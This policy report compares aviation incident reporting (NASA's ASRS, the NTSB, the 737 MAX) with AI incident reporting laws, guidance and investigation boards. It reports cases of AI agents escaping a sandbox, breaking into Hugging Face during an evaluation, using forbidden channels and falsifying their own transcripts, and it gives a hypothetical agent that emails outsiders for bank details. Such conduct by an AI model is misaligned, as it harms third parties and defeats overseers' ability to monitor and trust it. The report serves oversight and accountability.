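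Suppose a first officer misreads a chart on 1 June, descends 500 feet too low and corrects the mistake before it causes any harm. To qualify for protection, she must report it to NASA by 11 June, online or by post. Her name and contact details go on a detachable strip at the top of the form.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. They first check whether it describes a crime or an accident, which the system doesn't protect, or a hazard that someone should hear about at once. If the account is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter. NASA then returns the identification strip with a date stamp, as proof that she reported in time, and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and eventually destroy the original report.

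If the chart was misleading, NASA can alert whoever is able to correct it. It sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for others, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA can't order anyone to act, but in 2023, after it passed on a concern about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X.

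NASA sorts every report into a broad category but fully analyses only some, which it adds to a public database. Some years ago InvestigateWest put the share at 20% and quoted the system's director as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* tells users that the agency does not verify the reports. Because NASA destroys the originals, a later investigator also can't ask the first officer a new question.

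### What the promise covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The FAA may not use a report to NASA against anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn about the same event from another source, such as radar data, and find that the pilot broke a rule. It then waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions.

| Event | Does NASA pass on her name? | Can the FAA penalise her if it learns of the event elsewhere? |
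|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, reported within ten days | No | No, but it can still record a violation |
| The same, after an FAA finding against her in the past five years | No | Yes |
| Inadvertent violation, reported late | No | Yes |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | Yes |
| Accident | Yes, to the Safety Board and the FAA | Yes |
| Crime | Yes, to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes |

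The ten days run from the violation, or from when she knew or should have known about it. The waiver also excludes events that show she is not competent or qualified to fly. She can report as often as she likes, but she can expect the waiver only once in five years, because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. The waiver does not bind her airline, which could still discipline her if it found out. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme, and so do companies that disclose their own violations, as AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes.

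The original promise was broader until 1979. One report protected everyone involved in the event, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that a report existed. Langhorne Bond, the FAA's head at the time, wanted to end the immunity altogether. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. His critics replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

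The present rules are a compromise reached in that dispute. Some people feared that weaker immunity would cripple the system, but reporting grew, reaching about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). So reporting can survive without a full amnesty. Part of the growth may be less encouraging, because once a report protected only the person who filed it, everyone in the cockpit had a reason to file one, as Eisenbraun foresaw.

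### Why more reports don't mean more danger

The system now usually receives over 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). By contrast, Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, including an average of 11.8 fatal accidents a year.

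The number of reports depends on how many people fly, who has heard of the system and what they hope to gain from it. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and were back near their old level by 2023. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260, but these counts are weak evidence of which group makes more mistakes. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, received 14,972 reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

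A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate scheme for business aviation, monthly reports fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, or that fewer people may have been taking part.

Many people also file reports to protect themselves. King Air Magazine advises pilots to "file early and often", and NASA's slogan is "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" In the threshold model, a false alarm now has almost no consequences for the reporter, so people report nearly everything. Aviation can tolerate this because a report doesn't stop a flight and trained analysts sort the reports. But the share of reports that lead to an alert has dropped sharply. In the system's first quarter, according to its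 NASA project manager, Charles Billings, 1,464 reports led to 130 alerts, or about one for every 11. In February 2026 there were 36 alerts and 8,846 reports, or about one for every 250. The first reporters may have caught the obvious hazards, or protective filing may have added many reports that don't warrant an alert.

### How the Safety Board investigates accidents

The reporting system excludes accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them. The Board was part of the transport department until Congress made it independent in 1975. Later that year, its report on Flight 514 listed the FAA's failure to act on years of warnings as a contributing factor, a conclusion that would have been harder for an investigator inside the FAA to write.

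The Board relies on technical knowledge from the companies it investigates. It invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to join an investigation as *parties*, and the FAA takes part by law. Parties supply engineers and help gather the facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but the Board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits still has a reason to steer investigators towards pilot error, and it sees evidence before the victims' families do.

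The Safety Board sets the scope of its investigations and can punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to the evidence in an investigation after the company gave journalists unpublished details. Wijk and colleagues had no comparable power over OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could redact the public report.

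American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which lets the Board discuss causes without also deciding who pays. But courts admit factual reports by the Board's investigators, and the ban's wording doesn't cover criminal trials.

The Board can't enforce its recommendations either. In January 2025, half a century after Flight 514, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's other airport, Reagan National, killing 67 people. Findings posted by the blogger Kent (2026), apparently from the Board's report on this collision, criticise the FAA for not implementing earlier recommendations, and both the FAA and aircraft operators for not sharing and analysing data effectively. The Board had already disclosed that helicopters and airliners near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and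 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in just over three years before the collision, but these warnings didn't prevent it.

Many countries do worse at publishing what they learn from accidents. Investigators had released final reports on only about 58% of the world's airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41% of the fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures cited in Airways.

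### Has reporting made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since 1974, but reporting is only one possible reason. William Reynard, who ran the reporting system, credits better aircraft, cockpit electronics, air traffic control equipment and ground facilities in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The effects of the changes that followed Flight 514 are also hard to separate. Around the same time, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and it began adding altitude warnings to controllers' radar. Either could have prevented a similar crash without any incident reports.

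The best evidence for reporting is that it led people to fix specific hazards. Recipients responded to 108 of the 130 alerts in the first quarter and were acting on 70. In one early case, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet with the controller's permission, then learned after asking at least three times that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, and it gave the FAA a warning very close to the one Flight 514 lacked. The FAA then changed the procedure.

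Bond was less impressed, saying the FAA's regional directors all agreed that the system had told them nothing significant that they didn't already know. The directors had an interest in saying so, but NASA does not estimate the system's effect on accidents and calls the number prevented "unknowable". Researchers could learn more by comparing how often a hazard recurs after alerts that led to a repair and after alerts that nobody acted on.

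### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing's employees had noticed parts of the problem years earlier. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, an engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew of this result but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived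 undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Aviation's protections for pilots did not help these employees with their own managers.

One manager, Ed Pierson, did escalate. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to halt the production line because he feared that exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running. He was warning about factory work, and investigators blamed mainly the design, the pilots' training and, in Indonesia, maintenance, so it would be outcome bias to treat his warning as a prediction of the crashes. But Boeing couldn't have known then that it would prove less important than the engineer's question.

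The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had kept the same aircraft under control by switching off the system that moved its tail. Their log entry left out that step and the continuous stall warning they had heard. As in 1974, the next crew didn't learn what the previous one knew. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The people who made that decision already had the estimate, so more protection for reporters would not have changed it.

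Prosecutors later charged one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA. They relied heavily on chat messages in which he told a colleague about MCAS misbehaving in a simulator. A jury acquitted him in 2022, but other employees could reasonably conclude that writing such things down is risky.

Europe's support for just culture has not kept aviation staff out of court. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company Skyguide over a mid-air collision that killed 71 people in 2002. Three of the four were managers, so the court at least looked beyond the controller on duty.

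### What AI developers could copy

NASA's role would be the most useful part to copy. An engineer who noticed something odd could report it to an outside body that understood the technology and had no power over her career. The body would need funding that didn't depend on the developers' goodwill. It should tell her what happened to her report, which Reason thought necessary for people to keep reporting.

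The FAA's bargain is harder to reproduce because an AI engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend. She is more likely to fear dismissal, so the promise not to punish her must come from her employer. A developer could promise in its contracts not to discipline staff for inadvertent mistakes they report within ten days. This would be clearer than a general promise to forgive good-faith errors, because an engineer could check in advance whether she qualified. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff on call would have had until 7 July to report their part in the alert of 27 June. That was the day the evaluations restarted.

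Removing names would protect an engineer at an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. In the 1970s, the pilots' and controllers' organisations would not recommend the reporting system until the FAA agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database. With so many flights a day, this made people hard to identify. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and an engineer's colleagues would immediately recognise a description of an unusual failure. Developers could share some cases in closed meetings instead. The UK Flight Safety Committee has around 100 members, who discuss incidents under the Chatham House Rule, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. The rule lets those present use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

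Secrecy about designs makes it hard to report a problem such as unreadable reasoning, but it matters less for many other hazards. Airlines often fly the same aircraft, so one airline's report is useful to the rest and reveals little about the airline itself. Similarly, a developer could have warned others that its agents were using a package service to exchange messages, and it would not have had to reveal how it trained them.

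The speed at which AI models change is a bigger problem. A dangerous approach to an airport may stay dangerous for years, which gives analysts time to notice a pattern, but a developer may replace a model within months. Three years after NASA's system began, its advisers thought the database was only just becoming large enough to show trends. Alerts about single hazards would still help, but they would have to go out faster than NASA's. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by the end of the day after the restart, and an analyst with five working days to read a report might not have opened it by then.

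## Reporting duties and outside investigation of AI incidents

When OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, no American law clearly required it to tell a public authority. A spokesperson said it did so anyway. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to law enforcement. Reporting laws matter more when the victim hasn't noticed an attack and only the developer's staff know about it.

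### Why California did not require a report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, with the same high bar as in the law's whistleblower rules (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).
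3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

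At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth is more arguable. The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, but did not publish this until 16 days after Snow spoke. OpenAI could still reply that the deception did not make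 a catastrophe materially more likely, and the law doesn't say how to measure that.

In practice the developer makes this judgement first, and the state may never learn that one was needed. A developer that wrongly fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general enforces, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Hospital inspectors wonder about a clinic that reports no incidents, and California likewise can't conclude much from a lack of reports.

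Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after OpenAI's leaders, among others, opposed it. OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not obviously cover the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia, because the tip defeated no security. A duty to monitor also would not by itself require developers to report what they find.

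### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Illinois also became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. But lawmakers amended the act's definitions to follow California's closely, so the Hugging Face attack would probably not have counted as a reportable incident there either.

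The EU's AI Act is broader. It defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

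The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law also isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

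The reporting duty probably does not cover unreleased models, because it applies to models on the European market. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that there was nothing to report. The question may soon be tested. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

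| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Date for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's emergency office | 15 days after discovery | 4 August, if the law had covered it |
| RAISE Act | New York's state government | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 23 July, if the law had been in force and had covered it |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Five days after learning that the model was involved | 25 July |

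OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, before any of these dates. Shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because a deadline starts only when the developer knows what happened, and OpenAI took a week to find out. A duty to report earlier warning signs might have helped. A 15-day deadline starting with the alert of 27 June would have run out on 12 July, the second day of the attack, and one starting in late May would have run out a month before the attack.

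### What OpenAI told Brussels

EU officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. The officials were still considering whether they needed more formal steps, so the companies may have given informal notice rather than a report under the Act. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August.

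OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki that its agents took over in the spring. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it received the report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues had traced 14,666 edits on the site to 3,103 agents. OpenAI had publicly denied that the case was a security incident, so it seems to have reported the case even though it thought it might not have to.

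It was less forthcoming about an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. An engineer at OpenAI would struggle to work out from these three cases which events the company must report to the Commission.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance with much broader definitions. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency; and CISA, which helps defend civilian networks. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

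The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. It need not affect anyone outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. OpenAI's message board in May would have been a control incident, weeks before anyone attacked Hugging Face. The blocked connection that the hypothetical engineer saw on Monday would be a near miss.

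An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The TechRadar contributor calls this exclusion a blind spot because the victim is harmed either way. The distinction makes sense for studying why models misbehave on their own. But the person who first sees a strange log entry usually can't tell whether an attacker caused the action, so companies should collect both kinds of report and sort them later.

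The guidance recommends that companies choose criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance. It doesn't include a common scale, which the agencies list as future work. Until they produce one, developers may rate the same event differently, and a manager trying to meet a launch date has a reason to give it a low score. The choice of scale also affects the safety team. If the score depends on damage done, the message board would have ranked near the bottom in May and near the top in July. A scale based on how many controls an agent got past would be less vulnerable to outcome bias.

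According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the agencies want companies to keep the model's weights, its test environment, network logs and records of the actions that controls rejected as evidence. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the key facts, and companies should cross-check those facts with models from a different family. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

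Before restarting, a company should check that its monitors and shutdown tools work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. It should also record the decision to restart and the risk it accepted. If OpenAI had kept such a record on 7 July, reviewers could read what the person who approved the restart knew.

Companies report incidents in a set order, starting with the organisations their agents affected, including any that an agent only passed through on the way to its target. Next, they meet their legal duties to report. They then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, they inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

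Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. The lawyers expect this guidance to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. They also note that it does not address legal privilege, and they advise companies to put investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This advice is sensible for the company but less helpful to an engineer who wants her account to reach other developers, because the company has a reason not to share a privileged report.

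The guidance could also become binding through SB 53. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, according to the text on CounselStack. A developer that opts for the substitute and then fails to follow it breaks state law. But the substitute must be at least roughly as strict as California's rules, and voluntary guidance without fixed deadlines probably isn't strict enough.

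### The White House accord and task force

The accord that OpenAI's president signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that six companies had signed it, and that President Trump presented it as a way for them to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor who asks for incident reports will get only what the company chooses to provide.

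The administration's new Super Intelligence Force sounded firmer. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, at its first formal meeting it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches and other incidents. In early November, Hoefer described the federal system as still being set up.

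Congress has passed no general law on AI, so "must" may overstate the duty to report. Michael's process will also have to settle what counts as an incident, when "immediately" begins and who in government may read a report. The question of who may read reports may matter most for candour. Pilots trusted NASA's reporting system partly because NASA could not punish them. A developer may have reason to be careful about what it admits to the Department of War, because the department is a large customer for AI.

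### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a brief in September on how to close such gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
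4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face attack supports most of the list. It happened during an evaluation, and warning signs appeared weeks earlier. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. In the German case, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which made the researchers' job much easier, but investigators can't count on agents doing that.

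A duty to report near misses would change safety teams' work the most. At present, a team that spots an agent on a forbidden message board can treat it as an internal matter. If the law required a report, someone would have to write and sign an account of the event, and an executive would probably read it before it was sent. But staff might hesitate to record an event if the record obliged their employer to notify a regulator. The duty therefore works only if people who notice near misses have no reason to fear reporting them.

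### What a safe harbour would have to do

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise of lighter penalties, or none, for an organisation that reports early and fully. Simple arithmetic shows why a fine alone may not produce reports.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover an unreported incident. If they do, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $10 million, and the state will fine it another $1 million for failing to report. The expected cost of silence is 20% of $11 million, or $2.2 million. If a report would lead to the same lawsuits and lost customers, reporting would cost $10 million for certain. The fine would have to exceed $40 million before reporting became cheaper.

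A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting instead. In this example it would have to bring that cost below $2.2 million, which would be a large reduction. If most of the $10 million is compensation, the state could achieve this only at the expense of the people the developer harmed. Better ways of identifying agents would help by raising the chance of discovery. If that chance were 60%, silence would cost $6.6 million, and the safe harbour would only have to bring the cost of reporting below that. GovAI's fourth recommendation could therefore do as much for candour as its sixth.

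These numbers are invented, and executives may report incidents because they think it is right or because they expect staff to disclose them. The EU's maximum fine for these developers, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, is also far larger than California's. But the example shows why a pilot should test whether companies report incidents that nobody would otherwise have found.

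A safe harbour would also have to keep protecting a report after the agency that received it shares it with others in government. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its emergency office and attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and, as CBS News reported in November, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion article about ordinary cyberattacks, argues that the protections on a report should follow it from agency to agency, and the same reasoning applies to AI incident reports.

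Even a generous safe harbour for a company leaves its staff unprotected. A developer could earn leniency by reporting a near miss promptly, then dismiss the engineer who overlooked it and present her departure as a corrective step. A government could prevent this by giving the company lighter treatment only if it does not punish employees whose honest mistakes appear in the report.

### The case against wider reporting

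Critics of broad reporting duties are right to worry about the number of reports. Agents run into blocked connections all the time, and a cautious lawyer could call each one a reasonably foreseeable risk. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 reports would need about four working weeks to read them. In the threshold model, the company would be acting like the engineer's frightened colleague, who forwarded everything.

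A federal law on cyberattacks gives some idea of the scale of mandatory incident reporting. It will require critical infrastructure organisations to report an attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. CISA estimates that the law could cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*. Congress passed the law in 2022, and four years later CISA was still working on the final rule. AI reporting would involve far fewer companies, but the officials handling it would have less experience of the subject. California has yet to settle some basic choices, including how to sort incoming reports, according to *Trust but Verify*.

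The obvious answer is for developers to report individually each event in which an agent got past a control, and to send quarterly counts of the attempts that controls stopped. Officials would see a sudden rise in blocked connections without reading about every one. Developers would misclassify some events, but California has a bigger problem now, because the year's best-known AI incident may be missing from the first of the annual summaries that the emergency office must produce from January 2027.

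The objection that safe harbours shelter negligent companies is harder to answer. A developer that keeps running tests on the open internet could report each break-in within a day and pay no penalty. Aviation's limits partly address this, since the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations and not for someone it has recently found at fault. A pilot for AI developers could exclude repeated failures of the same control, deliberate concealment, and any incident the company already knew outsiders had discovered. It should not affect victims' claims. With those exclusions, a safe harbour is probably worthwhile, though a government should set an end date and publish how many reports it prompted.

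### An investigation board for AI

Governments learn from incident reports that something went wrong, but seldom why. The US federal government once had a body that examined serious cyberattacks in depth, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work the following year inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government and from private companies, some of which competed with firms the board might examine. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence.

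In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported on a breach of Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had broken in the year before and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the cause uncorrected for months. The board directed its criticism at the company and its leaders, not at individual engineers.

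So a board without legal powers can be blunt, at least with a company that sells a lot to the government and has good reason to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, but the board did not need an invitation from Microsoft.

The board depended on the president because an executive order had created it, so its members could be dismissed without Congress's approval. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed them, along with the members of the department's other advisory committees, while the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The board appears to have published nothing since.

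In September 2026 experts called for a new federal agency to investigate rogue AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board is the natural model, because Congress made it independent by law and it decides the scope of its own inquiries. A similar board could have started its examination of the Hugging Face attack in May, when a team first saw the message board. It could have asked the on-call staff what they were thinking on 27 June and asked their managers to say who approved the restart. Congress would have to protect those statements from disciplinary use, or the staff might refuse to answer questions, as pipeline employees did after the Bellingham accident.

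Workload would be a serious constraint. At the rate TechRadar's contributor counted between July and October, a board would face about 45 cases a year with outside victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews in about three years. A new board would need clear rules for choosing cases, and should include some near misses so that it doesn't study only failures that caused harm. For cases it doesn't investigate itself, it could check the company's own review and reopen it if something was missing.

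A board would also take time to create. The companies already have agreements with outside evaluators, so governments could get some of the benefit sooner by requiring developers to let the evaluator control the dates and questions after a serious incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that Wijk and colleagues did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. They had agreed not to discuss them, and a legal minimum would have made that negotiation unnecessary.

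### When the evaluator is part of the problem

Outside evaluators can contribute to incidents as well as investigate them. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding involving a testing partner left Anthropic's cybersecurity tests connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A review confined to Anthropic's safety team would miss the partner's role in the misunderstanding, and a review by the partner would tend to overlook Anthropic's.

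Commercial testing firms such as Irregular, which measures models' hacking ability for developers, have a further conflict of interest because the developers are their customers. A firm may lose a contract by admitting a mistake or by blaming the developer. The National Law Review article advises companies to check the notice, confidentiality and indemnity terms in their contracts. An indemnity clause gives each side a reason to blame the other for the failure.

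Government evaluators have no customers to lose, but incidents can still damage their reputations. The UK's AI Security Institute had incidents in its own tests in July 2026, and GovAI notes that government evaluators' disclosures are among the ways the public has learned of recent incidents. The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing, but it is still unclear who should examine an institute that others rely on to examine everyone else. The new American arrangements have a similar weakness because the NIST centre that will receive voluntary incident reports also tests frontier models. A developer could end up reporting a failed test to the people who ran it.

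The reporting laws mostly do not cover evaluators. SB 53 requires the developer to report, even when the incident happened on someone else's machines. An evaluator's employee can file a report through the state's online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but only as a member of the public. The October guidance is better because it covers organisations that train or evaluate agents and recommends that they share lessons with one another.

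Finding reviewers without a stake will be difficult because the field is small. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. None of this implies misconduct, but a rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer, an evaluator or a regulator might leave no one who understood the logs. A more realistic rule would bar anyone who designed, ran or approved a test from deciding what went wrong in it, and require reviewers to publish their other connections so that readers can allow for them.

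## Sharing incident records between developers and with the public

After Anthropic's misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, competitors that also use such firms had good reason to check that their own offline tests were really offline, and they needed details of the incident to know what to check. Yet GovAI points out that even the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry. What developers can share depends on their *incident records*, the stored accounts of each incident's timeline, evidence, causes and corrective steps.

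### What a useful record contains

A good incident record lets someone who was not there work out what happened and whether it could happen at their own company. It should include a timeline from the first sign of trouble to the last repair, the model involved, and the tools, accounts and network access the model had. It should quote the model's instructions in full, so that readers can tell whether the model broke a rule or, as with the Philadelphia tip form, nobody had written one. It should also cover which controls were running, who noticed the problem and how, and whether anyone had noticed it earlier. It should end with the causes and the corrective steps, with an owner and a date for each step.

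Some parts of an incident record are hard to write when AI is involved. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed how an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They therefore depend on logs from the time. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) adds in its slides for the workshop that it is difficult to infer the causes of a model's behaviour from what people can observe. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, and TechRadar's contributor advises companies to treat it as a claim and compare it with logs that the agent couldn't reach. This is sensible because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their transcripts.

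Staff won't fill in a long form for every oddity. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recommends in *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) that near-miss reports be anonymous and have very few fields, such as only the factors the reporter believes contributed. A developer can keep the form short and still get a full record if the engineer writes a few lines and an investigator fills in the rest.

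Several fields in an incident record can harm someone if the wrong person reads them. An account of who saw what, and when, can get an engineer fired. Training details can help a competitor, and a description of how an agent escaped can help an attacker until everyone with the same weakness has fixed it. Transcripts may include strangers' personal data. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants also recognised a conflict between protecting sensitive information and giving investigators the prompts, outputs and records of tool use they want, since all of these may contain it.

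### One incident in three versions

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model as an agent that does office work. On 3 March the agent has to settle invoices in a practice mailbox, and one invoice, from a fictional supplier, has no reference number. The agent finds a real company with the same name and emails its accounts department through a mail server that another team left open. A clerk replies with a customer's bank details. The engineer on call sees the reply the next morning and stops the test.

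She had received an alert about the server on 2 March, but a colleague told her he had already closed it. The head of testing had also postponed a block on outgoing mail for a week because it would have delayed a launch.

This would probably be a control incident under October's federal guidance. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised communication with outside parties among the agencies' examples. The company might write three versions of the record.

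| | Company's full file | For other developers | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
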